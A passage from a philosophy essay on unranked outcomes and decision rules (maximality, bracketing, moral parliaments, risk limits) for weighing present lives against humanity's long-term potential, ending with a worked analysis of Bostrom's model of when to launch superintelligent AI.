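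Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from two people to two groups, which makes it relevant to catastrophes. In one such case, two civilizations never meet, and each will suffer either the war outcome or the loss outcome. They suffer different catastrophes in the mixed gamble and the same one in the shared gamble. Under the same range of exchange rates, one catastrophe of each kind is unranked against two wars and against two losses, so the same conflict arises. Someone could avoid it by saying that the two catastrophes become comparable when there is another civilization, but it is hard to see why its existence would make them comparable.

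Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good, because it rules out a separate concern for how equal people's lives turn out. Tarsney and colleagues think that people who accept incomparability would do better to reject Negative Dominance, especially if they understand incompleteness as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. If they are right, the argument doesn't undermine using a range of exchange rates. It is a bigger problem for people who judge options state by state, since their view implies Negative Dominance.

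### The money pump

Repeated choices can lead to a worse outcome even without risk. Someone who has A can swap it for B, and then swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. Maximality, the rule that an option is permissible if no available option is better, permits both swaps if B is unranked against both A and A−. If she makes both, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

Successive governments could do the same. The first sets up a programme that will prevent the war outcome. The second cancels it and spends the money on preventing the loss outcome. The third switches back, but the trained staff have left, and the revived programme will save only 3.9 billion of the four billion people. Each government can truthfully say that its choice was no worse than what it replaced, yet together they have let 100 million more people die than the first programme would have, and gained nothing.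 Since the range starts at one billion deaths, the third government could have defended switching back even to a programme that saved barely more than one billion people.

Complete rankings would not prevent this if the governments disagreed. Suppose the first and third count the loss outcome as one billion deaths and the second counts it as six billion. Each government has an exact exchange rate, but they still make the same switches as before because they lack a shared rate or a plan that binds them all.

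A single chooser is a fairer test. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires a money-pump argument to show that an otherwise rational person would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which offers were coming. Someone with cyclic preferences can often avoid this by looking ahead, but a clever exploiter can arrange the offers so that looking ahead leads her to pay at the first step. Gustafsson claims there is also a compelling money-pump argument for completeness.

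Looking ahead gives more protection to someone with unranked options. Before she swaps A for B, she can ask what she will do when someone offers her A− for B. If she expects to accept, the first swap would leave her with A−, so she should refuse it. If she expects to keep B, she can make the swap, because B is no worse than A. She loses only if she wrongly predicts that she will keep B. This could happen because her preferences do not settle what she will do at the second step, but nothing forces her to end up with A−.

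The argument needs another assumption to show that she *would* lose, such as a rule of caution that she should never enter a situation where she might permissibly end up worse off if entering it cannot make her better off. The obvious reply is that she can enter it and not make the bad choice. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

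She could also remember giving up A and refuse anything worse than A. Bales and colleagues mention proposals that she take her past decisions into account, or make plans and stick to them, but they leave the problem to others. *Money-Pump Arguments* rules out relying on past decisions by appealing to Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only what she can still reach matters to what it is rational to choose now.

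That principle is plausible for someone who ranks everything she can still reach, since her history adds nothing to that ranking, but much less plausible for someone whose values leave two options open and who knows that one of them would complete a pointless loss. Relying on memory does have the odd consequence that two governments with the same values and options could be permitted different choices. A government that had inherited the programme against the loss outcome, with no earlier programme to remember, could switch to the weaker war programme, while one that remembered cancelling a better programme could not. But this seems a small drawback compared with losing 100 million lives.

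### The case for completeness

If every pair of outcomes were ranked, we could keep Negative Dominance, Independence and Unidimensional Expectations together. Lederman accepts that this is some evidence for completeness but thinks it is weak. How outcomes rank may be a separate question from how gambles rank. We can easily tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, but people disagree about how to compare casino gambles with dollar prizes, and some doubt that there is always an answer. Their disagreement gives us no reason to doubt the ranking of the bundles.

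He also asks how we could persuade someone to complete her preferences. If she knows that neither of two outcomes is better and that nothing else is at stake, she has good reason to ignore advice to do so.

The puzzles count more against the view that the catastrophes are incomparable than against the view that "worse" is vague across a range of exchange rates. If "worse" is vague, the failure of Negative Dominance is not very surprising, because a gamble can be better at every rate in the range even though each of its prizes is worse at some rate. The same pattern is harder to explain if, as Raz thinks, the catastrophes are incomparable. The puzzles do not reveal the exchange rate on either view.

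Even if we accept gaps in the ranking of outcomes, we can still have reason to choose one gamble over another. The government's project saves 250 million lives and 10% of humanity's potential on average, so it has a positive expected value at any exchange rate above zero. Someone with no idea of the right rate would still have good reason to launch it. But many policies save lives on average while harming humanity's future, or protect that future while losing lives, and we often can't rank those from the odds alone.

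## Decision rules that remain when options are unranked

A government sometimes has to choose between saving lives now and protecting humanity's future, even without a single exchange rate between them. It could use any of several rules, and a small example shows how much their results differ. Suppose the government can afford only one of four programmes. Each saves some present lives, measured in millions, and some of humanity's long-term potential, measured in units. The exchange rate *r* is how many million lives count the same as one unit of potential, and any rate from 0.5 to 2 is acceptable. A programme's score is the lives it saves, in millions, plus *r* times the units of potential it saves.

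| Programme | Present lives | Future value | Score at *r* = 0.5 | Score at *r* = 4/3 | Score at *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 11 | 12.67 | 14 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 8.5 | 12.67 | 16 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 7 | 10.33 | 13 |
| E | 7.9 | 3.5 | 9.65 | 12.57 | 14.9 |

B is better than C at every rate because it saves more of both. A is better than B when the rate is below 4/3 and worse when it is above.

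### Maximality and the range of rates

Maximality needs only the range of acceptable rates. It forbids a programme if some other programme beats it at every rate in the range, and permits everything else. Here it forbids C and permits A, B and E. A beats E only below a rate of 1.4, and B beats E only above about 1.27, so neither beats E across the whole range.

Maximality permits any option unless another available option is better. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, think it is the natural rule for someone who judges actions by their consequences. If no available option is better than a given one, forbidding it would make what people may do depend on something other than how good the options are.

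Maximality may permit too much. How much it permits depends on the ends of the range, which are as hard to defend as any single rate. It would permit only A with a range from 0.5 to 1.2, and only B with a range from 1.5 to 2.

### An option that is never best

Permitting E is odd, because at every rate either A or B beats it. Hare's prospectism is stricter and permits only options that are best at some acceptable rate, which leaves A and B.

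Whether the stricter rule is right depends partly on why the programmes are unranked. If "better" is vague, as Broome thinks, then either A or B is definitely better than E, though there is no fact about which, so choosing E is definitely a mistake. If the programmes are incomparable, as Raz would say, then E is worse than neither A nor B, and there is no hidden rate at which it is worse.

Another argument against E is that the government could do better by tossing a coin between A and B. The toss saves 8 million lives and 3.5 units of potential on average. E saves the same potential but only 7.9 million lives, so the toss has a higher expected score at every rate. More generally, if the acceptable rates form an unbroken range that includes its endpoints, then for any option that is never best, some lottery among the other options has a higher expected score at every rate in the range.

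Elliott Thornley used mixtures of this kind to rule out options that are never best in an entry for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). The online event was for critics of the claim that we cannot tell which actions have better effects overall. Two other entries, *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* and *Maximality Is the Wrong Decision Rule for a Vague Representor*, also oppose maximality.

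Someone can resist the coin-toss argument by accepting Negative Dominance, since neither result of the toss is better than E. But that principle is hard to combine with a range of exchange rates, so people who use such a range have good reason to adopt the stricter rule. That rule requires them to compare all the options at once. An agency that compares proposals in pairs will never find the reason to drop E, and if someone withdraws A, E becomes permissible again.

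### Getting down to one answer

Officials who want a rule that leaves only one programme could settle unranked cases with a tie-break, such as choosing whichever permissible programme saves the most present lives, which selects A. But this tie-break always gives the same answer as fixing the exchange rate at 0.5, because a programme that saves more lives and less potential than another loses to it at every rate only if it loses at the lowest one. The tie-break therefore has to be justified in the same way as a rate of 0.5.

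Hill (2016) considers how to choose when a ranking is incomplete because of beliefs rather than values, in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*. Suppose you have drawn a ball from an urn fifteen times, putting it back each time, and nine of the draws were black. You might accept a bet that wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. But you might have no settled preference about the same bet with amounts 100,000 times larger, because your evidence is too weak for those stakes.

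Hill describes two strategies for people who must choose anyway. One is to rely only on beliefs held with enough confidence for the stakes, as a governor might when deciding whether to permit a nuclear plant. The other is to act on hunches, as a general might in the heat of battle. An official with a hunch that the exchange rate is about 1 would choose A. An official who trusts only the full range of rates needs a further rule. Hill examines one that judges each option by its worst case.

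Choosing the programme with the best worst case is unreliable when the range is of exchange rates, because the choice can depend on whether we count gains or losses. If we count what each programme saves, all of them score lowest at a rate of 0.5, where A is best, so the rule selects A. If we count what each fails to save from a baseline of 10 million lives and 5 units of potential, A loses 3 units, B loses 4 million lives, and E loses 2.1 million lives and 1.5 units. The worst rate is then 2, at which A's loss counts as 6, E's as 5.1 and B's as 4, so the rule selects B. Unclear probabilities don't cause this problem, because the value of a fixed baseline depends on the exchange rate but not on the probabilities.

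Another cautious rule is to minimize the largest amount by which a programme could fall short of the best one. Measured in millions of lives, the largest shortfall is 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 1.35 for E, so the rule selects E, which is not the best programme at any exchange rate. If we divide each shortfall by the exchange rate to measure it in units of potential, the largest shortfalls become 1, 5 and 2.7, and the rule selects A. Maximality and the stricter rule avoid both problems because they depend only on which programme is ahead at each rate.

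It may seem sensible to use a wider range when more is at stake, but Hill shows that this can produce a circular ranking. Suppose your best estimate of an event's probability is 60%, but you consider anything from 40% to 80% when a comparison includes a possible loss of 2,000. You judge each option by its worst case:

- You prefer 500 for certain to a gamble that wins 4,100 if the event happens and loses 2,000 otherwise, because at 40% the gamble is worth only 440.
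- You prefer that gamble to one that pays 1,000 or nothing, because at 40% the safer gamble is worth only 400.
- You prefer the safer gamble to the certain 500, because without a large possible loss you use 60%, at which it is worth 600.

Hill shows that the ranking can be transitive only if the range used to value an option depends on that option's own stakes, not on the stakes of the option it is compared with. An agency that uses a wider range of exchange rates for large decisions should therefore set each option's range by that option's own stakes.

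### Bracketing unclear consequences

When the probabilities are unclear, Kollin and colleagues propose instead that we *bracket*, or set aside, the consequences we cannot compare and base our decision on the rest.

Their main example, adapted from Mogensen, is a choice between two charities. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation would buy bed nets that save a child, which is worth 10. A donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation would grant a wish to a critically ill child, which is worth 1. The choice may also affect whether humanity runs out of resources, in which case the future is worth −100 instead of 50. The probability of running out is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish, but anything from 0.3 to 0.8 after a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation.

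| Donation | Probability that resources run out | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | 0.3 | 1 − 30 + 35 = 6 |
| Nets, lowest probability | 0.3 | 10 − 30 + 35 = 15 |
| Nets, highest probability | 0.8 | 10 − 80 + 10 = −60 |

The wish is worth 6 and the nets are worth somewhere between −60 and 15, so maximality permits either donation. Most people would still say the money should go to the nets.

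*Bottom-up bracketing* considers each beneficiary separately, sets aside anyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the effects on everyone else. *Top-down bracketing* uses groups of beneficiaries whose combined comparison is clear but would become unclear if the group were any larger. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one.

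Kollin and colleagues say that both versions of bracketing set aside the future and favour the nets by 10 to 1. This doesn't quite follow from their numbers. If the probability after a donation for nets is at least 0.3, the nets cannot make the future better than the wish does. By their definition, the comparison for the future is then clear and favours the wish, and neither version ranks the donations. The example works if the range starts at 0.2 instead, so that the nets might also lower the risk. The nets are then worth between −60 and 30 in total, the comparison for the future is unclear, and both versions favour the nets.

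### Bottom-up or top-down

The two versions give different answers in another of the paper's cases. Two programmes, which we can call North and South, affect three people, and the outcomes depend on an event whose probability could be anything.

| Programme | Welfare if the event happens | Welfare if it does not | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| South | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

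North is better for the first person, but for each of the other two it is unclear which programme is better. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets those two aside and selects North, although South produces more welfare whatever happens. Top-down bracketing selects South, because the comparison for all three people together is clear. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

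Impartial Partially (2026), a pseudonymous critic, defends the opposite choice in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. On this account, our reasons to help come from individual people, so we should first ask which programme gives each person better prospects. The first person can object if we choose South. Given what we know, the others cannot object to either programme, so we should choose North.

This is hard to accept because we know that if we choose North, one person will lose 20 units and the other two will gain only 11 between them, whether or not the event happens. We don't know which person will lose. Top-down bracketing seems safer for catastrophes, where nobody can name the victims in advance.

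Both versions can rank options in a circle. In the paper's example, the probability of the event is again completely unclear, and there are two beneficiaries.

| Option | Welfare if the event happens | Welfare if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Y | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Z | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

X ranks above Y because X is better for the first person and it is unclear which is better for the second. Y ranks above Z for the same reason. But Z ranks above X because Z is better for the second person either way, by enough to outweigh the first person's loss.

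Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose rather than of which outcome is better, and that a theory of choice may allow circles. In a single choice, they would forbid an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. All three options pass that test. For a series of choices, they first discard any plan that the chooser would have reason to abandon on grounds of total expected value, then apply bracketing to the remaining plans. This prevents money pumps, but they are not confident that they have found the best version of the rule. It may not recommend gathering information that would clarify an unclear comparison, even when doing so seems plainly required.

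Brian Hedden has a more basic objection, which Kollin and colleagues discuss. If two options are on a par for someone, her reasons for each do not cancel out, so a small reason from somebody else need not decide between them. Kollin and colleagues reply that this depends on a particular account of how reasons combine. That is fair, but bracketing also depends on such an account, and its main support is that it gives the answer people expect about the nets.

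### Bracketing when the gap lies in values

Kollin and colleagues developed bracketing for imprecise probabilities. They do not address incommensurable values, though they suggest that bracketing might be extended to people who recognize several values. In the menu of four programmes, bracketing has nothing to set aside, because A is clearly better for present lives and B is clearly better for the future. Only the overall comparison is unclear, and bracketing cannot compare one clear gain with another.

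Bracketing has much more effect when options are unranked because of a neutral range for added lives. In the earlier case with a trillion later people at welfare 40, such a range left the war outcome and the loss outcome unranked. If we treat critical levels as Kollin and colleagues treat probabilities, the value of each later life is unclear. Both versions of bracketing then compare the outcomes by the four billion deaths, so the government should prevent the war.

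Bracketing would therefore let Setiya conclude, as neutrality alone would not, that extra lives do not cancel the deaths of people who already exist, and that peace and a war that kills 99% of people both rank above a war that kills everyone.

Bracketing leads to the same circularity that made strong neutrality impossible as a claim about goodness. In the example of Adam, Eve and Cain, suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 4. Bracketing ranks A above C, because it ignores Cain's existence and Eve has 4 in A but 3 in C. It ranks C above B, as before. But it treats A and B as equal, because Adam and Eve do equally well in each. Someone who sees bracketing as a rule for choice can accept this, but she can no longer say that she is choosing the better outcome.

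The two versions also differ on a future under AI control. Suppose that in the earlier case, where a takeover leaves a trillion later people with welfare 39 instead of 40, they are a different trillion people from those who would otherwise have been born. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside everyone who exists in only one of the two futures, so it leaves out the trillion-unit loss and ranks the war as worse. Top-down bracketing compares the two equally large populations as a whole and counts the loss. Impartial Partially considers a small case of this kind, a choice between creating one person at welfare 10 and a different person at welfare 5. It suggests that the two options may be equally choiceworthy, which anyone who accepts the No-Difference View has to reject.

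In a comment on Impartial Partially's essay, Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, raised a problem about people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose Alice will have a happy life only if we choose a certain option. If her welfare counts as zero when she doesn't exist, she gives us a reason to choose that option. But huge numbers of possible people like her may give us reasons for opposite choices, and the overall comparison may be as unclear as before. If her existence cannot be compared with her non-existence, bracketing leaves her out. Impartial Partially replies that it should not leave her out if her life would be terrible, since her suffering would be a reason against creating her. This is the procreation asymmetry again, and bracketing needs an answer to it before anyone can apply it to extinction.

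Another commenter on the essay describes an act that gives you a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and has large effects on the future that nobody can assess. Those effects might more than compensate the injured person, so it is unclear whether the act is worse for her overall. Bracketing therefore removes her from consideration and seems to require the act for the sake of the snack. Impartial Partially answers that the net effect on her may be clearer than the example assumes, and that we have other moral reasons not to injure people. A third commenter, Jim Buhler, points out that you don't know how the snack will affect your own life overall either, so bracketing should remove you as well. This avoids the bad advice, but the same reasoning would remove most of the people bracketing was supposed to help.

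### Bracketing moral views

Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, applies the method to moral uncertainty, in which someone gives some weight to several moral views. Suppose a minister gives some weight to the view that any exchange rate from 0.5 to 2 is acceptable, which does not rank programmes A and B, and some to the view that rescuing living people comes first, which favours A. DiGiovanni would let her set aside the first view and follow the second. He argues that a view on which neither option is more choiceworthy gives no reason to object to either choice.

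DiGiovanni's rule works from the top down, so a view that does not rank the options by itself can still count if adding it to other views gives a clear result. *Impartial Partially* argues that this is inconsistent with his own argument, because a view that gives no reason to object to any option should drop out before we combine the others.

The result can also depend on how we divide the views. The minister could replace her view about the whole range with two exact views, one with a rate of 0.5 and one with a rate of 2. Neither drops out, and if she gives enough weight to the rate of 2, the combined result favours B. Ameenah, who wrote one of the entries that the EA Forum selected, argues that DiGiovanni's method needs a rule for dividing views, and suggests accepting a result only if it holds on every legitimate division. That would remove some arbitrary results, but it would also leave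 more options unranked, and somebody would still have to decide which divisions are legitimate.

### Commitment across several choices

Maximality and the stricter rule can both go wrong when a government applies them to one decision at a time. Suppose it chooses B over A, giving up four million lives to gain three units of potential. A year later, in an unrelated decision, it gives up three units of potential to save two million lives. The first choice is best if a unit of potential is worth two million lives, and the second is best if a unit is worth half a million, so both rules permit both choices. Together, the choices lose two million lives and leave potential unchanged.

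Chang's account of parity could prevent this. When two options are equally good, you may choose either, whatever else you choose. When they are incomparable, there is no rational answer to which you should choose. When they are on a par, you may choose either, but your earlier choices limit your later ones. If you have passed up an improved version of one option in favour of another, you may not later switch to the unimproved version. By extension, a government that has given up 4/3 of a million lives for each unit of potential should not later give up potential to save half as many lives per unit.

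If commitments can create reasons, as Chang thinks, the government could also commit itself to protecting the future, choose B and use a rate above 4/3 from then on. This would make its decisions consistent without pretending to have discovered the correct rate.

It is harder to see why such a commitment should bind anyone else. Chang believes that parity allows each of us to be a distinct rational agent who cares about different things. That makes sense for someone choosing a career, but a state acts for millions of people who already care about different things, and those who would have lived under A have made no commitment to the future. A new government with a different commitment could also reverse the policy, and the pointless losses would return.

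### Separate limits on each kind of risk

A regulator could avoid exchange rates by setting one limit for deaths and another for lost potential. Suppose a programme may lose at most 4 million of the possible 10 million lives and at most 2 of the possible 5 units of potential. B and E pass. A fails because it loses 3 units, and C fails because it loses 5 million lives. If the regulator lowers the limit on deaths to 3 million, only E passes. If it also lowers the limit on lost potential to 1 unit, no programme passes.

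The same method works with probabilities. The rules might allow no more than a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people, and no more than a one-in-a-million chance of permanently losing humanity's potential. People who disagree about the exchange rate between these two losses might still agree on both limits, which is an advantage for a law or a treaty.

But limits are crude. A would fail the regulator's original test even if it saved 50 million lives, because nothing can make up for exceeding the limit on lost potential. Any two programmes that pass count as equally acceptable, however different they are. And when stricter protection against one risk increases the other, the regulator has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other, which the limits were supposed to avoid. Limits therefore work best for excluding programmes that nearly everyone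 finds too dangerous, and choosing among the rest requires another rule.

### Voting and bargaining among moral views

A *moral parliament* treats a decision as if delegates for different moral views had to make it together. Each view gets seats in proportion to how plausible it seems. Suppose one group of delegates uses a rate of 0.5 and holds 55% of the seats, while another uses a rate of 2 and holds the rest. The first group can impose A by a simple majority. If a few seats move to the second group, it can impose B instead. On a single vote, a view with 45% of the seats has no more influence than one with 5%.

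Bargaining gives the smaller group more influence. One method multiplies the two groups' gains over the outcome that will follow if the delegates fail to agree, and chooses the programme with the largest product. If disagreement leads to C, each group's gain from a programme is that programme's score minus C's score, both calculated at the group's own rate.

| Programme | Gain at *r* = 0.5 | Gain at *r* = 2 | Product |
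|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| E | 2.65 | 1.9 | 5.04 |

The delegates choose E, which looks like a reasonable compromise, but if they can toss a coin between A and B, both groups should prefer the toss because it gains them 2.75 and 2 on average. The result also depends on what happens if the delegates disagree, so someone who controls that fallback can control the result. If disagreement means that no programme goes ahead and nothing is saved, the products are 154 for A, 136 for B and about 144 for E, so the delegates choose A.

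Bargaining works better over a series of decisions. The group that cares more about present lives can give way on a programme where much of the future is at stake, in return for support on one that saves many people now. This could prevent the pointless pair of choices described above, since both groups would do better by avoiding it. The delegates still have to decide which views to represent, and how to treat delegates who give one kind of loss lexical priority and will never bargain.

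### Who may choose for everyone

If A, B and E are all permissible, it does not follow that anyone who can carry out one of them may do so. Under B, four million people die whom A would have saved, and the fact that B is permissible does not explain why the person who chose it had the right to choose for them. Someone who chooses between two careers that are on a par mostly bears the result herself, but the results of a choice between catastrophes fall mostly on other people.

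If the exchange rate were put to a vote, all the voters would be people alive now, who gain directly from a low rate. The people who would gain from a high rate cannot vote. A legislature could give seats to representatives of future people, but the number of seats would partly determine the rate. Hill describes a similar choice for groups whose members disagree. They can consider the full range of their members' opinions, as some associations do, or follow the board of directors, as many firms do. When a decision may kill people who had no part in it, considering the full range is easier to justify, at least for excluding options.

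Treating people equally does not settle the procedure either, because, as Impartial Partially notes, drawing on Daniel Muñoz, we can count people equally in several ways. If each person gets an equal vote, the larger group wins. If everyone has an equal power to veto any requirement to save the other side, we are not even required to save two people instead of one. A lottery in which each person has an equal chance of deciding the outcome gives the smaller group some chance, and with these options it also does better on average than the compromise programme. But few governments could defend tossing a coin over millions of lives, even if they could show that they had no better reason for choosing.

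It also matters whether anyone can revise the decision. If a government protects humanity's potential, later generations can adopt a different exchange rate and act on it, which they cannot do if that potential is lost. This is a reason for caution about any programme that risks the whole future on one group's judgment, but it does not justify ignoring present deaths, because those who die also lose their say in every later decision.

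## A worked case: when to launch advanced AI

A failed launch of a superintelligent AI could kill everyone and end humanity's future. But while we wait for a safer launch, people go on dying of diseases that such an AI might cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out how long to wait if we count only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, which he says in the paper's forum version "might never get done". His model therefore gives us one of the two scores we need to compare present lives with long-term potential, and we can add the other.

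### Life expectancy and the risk of a launch

Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He assumes that if a launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately, each person can expect (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 97%.

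The threshold is lower if a successful launch would bring smaller benefits. If success raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, launching would increase life expectancy overall only if the risk was below 33%. The threshold would be 67% if life after the launch was also twice as good. Many people also value extra years less once they already have centuries ahead of them. Using the middle estimate of this effect that Bostrom takes from health economics, the 97% threshold falls to about 93%.

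He compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, while 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. If the launch comes after *t* years and the risk has by then fallen to *p*(*t*), each person can expect

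40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) × 1,400 years.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Some of the waiting times that maximize this total are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
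|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching early usually makes sense if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and launching fairly early makes sense if it is very fast, because research soon makes most of the safety gains it can.

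In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study it directly. The best policy is often to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or by becoming permanent, and says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

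The forum version and the one on Bostrom's website are both numbered 1.0, but an important sentence differs. On the website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, while in the forum version he calls this only "plausible". In late November he was still putting the possible life expectancy at 1,200 to 1,400 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026).

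### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, yet in this paper he leaves out everyone who is not yet alive. Häggström expects that Bostrom, when challenged, will disown the conclusions by saying they follow from a view he was only exploring. He thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave an analysis that includes future people for later.

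Häggström also objects that the model ignores most of what people want. He guesses that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. Someone who cares only about the length of her own life and refuses a 20% risk must think that 1,400 years would be less than 1.25 times as good as 40. It is hard to believe that many people think this, so those who refuse probably care about something else, such as their children or humanity's survival. They may also distrust the promise of 1,400 years.

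Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. This is a reasonable demand for an action that might kill everyone, but a majority could vote for a delay that many old and sick people would not survive. Bostrom answers a similar objection beneath the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying we can study how a choice affects different interests without settling who should make it.

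In the same discussion, he says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though it might be part of a more complex view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". That answers the charge that he has abandoned future generations. But he also writes in the paper, without qualification, that surgery is the right analogy, and a reader could easily take this for his overall verdict.

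A footnote in Bostrom's paper shows how much the missing delegates matter. It lets *p* stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass his test, because 4% of 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40. If nobody knew who would survive, each person's prospects would be the same as in a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone. The two launches differ greatly for humanity's future, because the first would leave 320 million survivors who could rebuild, much like Parfit's 99% war, while the second would probably leave nobody.

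### Long-term potential as a second score

We can keep Bostrom's figures, including a death rate of 1/40 a year before the launch, and add the chance that humanity keeps its long-term potential. Suppose that a failed launch destroys all of that potential, a successful one preserves it, and nothing else threatens it. A launch now would have a 20% chance of failing. Safety research takes ten years to halve that risk in the slow case and halves it every year in the fast case.

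| Option | Risk at launch | Expected years for each person alive now | Chance that humanity keeps its potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
| Slow case: wait ten years | 10% | 990 | 90% |
| Fast case: wait two years | 5% | 1,267 | 95% |

In the slow case, about 22% of people die before the launch, and the rest have a 90% chance of gaining 1,400 years of life. Averaged over everyone, including those who die before the launch, that is a gain of 981 years per person, plus about nine years lived during the wait. Existing people do better if the launch happens now, but waiting is better for humanity's potential.

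The difference of 130 years, multiplied by eight billion people, is just over a trillion life-years. Waiting raises the chance of keeping humanity's potential by ten percentage points, so it is better overall only if the future is worth more than about 10 trillion life-years. That is 7.4 billion lives if later people also live for 1,400 years, which is fewer than there are today, or 130 billion lives if they live for 80 years.

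In the fast case, waiting two years is better than launching now for both the life-years of existing people and the survival of humanity's potential. Anyone who values both should prefer to wait, however they weigh one against the other.

The conflict in the slow case depends heavily on the assumption that success would bring very long lives. If life expectancy after success were less than about 89 years, waiting ten years would be better on both scores. At 1,200 years, the lower end of the range that IBTimes UK reports, the scores still conflict, but the future would need to be worth only 8.8 trillion life-years to justify waiting.

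The result depends just as much on the death rate. A rate of 1/40 a year gives the right average of 40 years, but it treats people of all ages as equally likely to die, when most people alive now will not die for decades. In a population of eight billion, it implies about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. With 170,000 deaths a day, waiting ten years would give each person about 1,176 years, more than launching now. By Bostrom's formula, the best choice in the slow case would then be to wait roughly ten years, and the conflict would disappear. The death rate would rise as the same people grew older, but waiting would still be better unless the rate averaged more than about 1.25% a year over the decade. The conflict would return if safety research were so slow that ten years reduced the risk only to 15%, because waiting would then give 1,111 years,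 slightly less than launching now.

An average also hides disagreement among the living. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% yearly risk of death could expect about 1,261 years of life if the launch came in ten years at 10% risk, so she should prefer to wait, while someone who is dying should want an immediate launch. Bostrom accepts that interests differ in this way, and argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would favour an earlier launch.

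### How long each side would wait

In the fast case, with Bostrom's death rate, existing people's life expectancy is highest if the launch is delayed by 2.6 years. A longer delay lowers their life expectancy but still makes humanity's future safer, so the two aims conflict again.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching advanced AI, which falls with waiting, with the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Binder finds that a launch risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who value only their own survival should accept a higher risk.

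Suppose other dangers have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying humanity's potential. Someone who cared only about that potential would wait about seven years in the fast case and 38 years in the slow case. In a moral parliament, delegates for existing people would want to wait 2.6 years in the fast case and not at all in the slow case. Both sides would therefore agree to wait at least 2.6 years in the fast case and would bargain over the next four or five. In the slow case, they would bargain over the full 38 years.

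How much they disagree therefore depends largely on how quickly safety research reduces risk, and better evidence about that could settle more than an argument about values. But once further delay is bad for existing people and good for humanity's future, evidence alone cannot settle how long to wait.

### Maximality and bracketing

Suppose any value from one trillion to 100 trillion life-years is acceptable for humanity's future. For each option, we can multiply that value by the chance that humanity survives and add the expected life-years of existing people to get a total in trillions of life-years.

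| Option | Future worth 1 trillion | Future worth 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 9.8 | 89.0 |
| Slow case: wait ten years | 8.8 | 97.9 |
| Fast case: wait two years | 11.1 | 105.1 |

In the slow case, launching now is better at the low value and waiting is better at the high value, so maximality permits either. In the fast case, waiting two years is better across the whole range, so maximality rules out launching now.

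A neutral range for added lives can undermine even the second verdict. In the earlier example, a trillion later lives at welfare 40 contributed between −10 trillion and +40 trillion units, depending on the critical level. If we treat a unit of welfare as a year of life, the slow case remains unranked. But in the fast case, at the highest critical level, launching now totals 0.96 trillion units and waiting two years totals only 0.64 trillion. At that level the later lives make the world worse, and waiting makes it more likely that people will live them. Waiting is then not better overall, even though it is better for everyone alive and more likely to preserve humanity. This is greediness again, and a good reason to distrust a neutral range that reaches so high.

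For someone who is neutral about added lives, bracketing avoids this result by setting the later people aside and ranking the options by their effects on existing people. It then favours launching now in the slow case and waiting two years in the fast case, as Bostrom's model does. If she instead considers the future clearly good but does not know how much weight to give it, bracketing has nothing to set aside. It still favours waiting in the fast case, where both scores agree, but gives no answer in the slow case.

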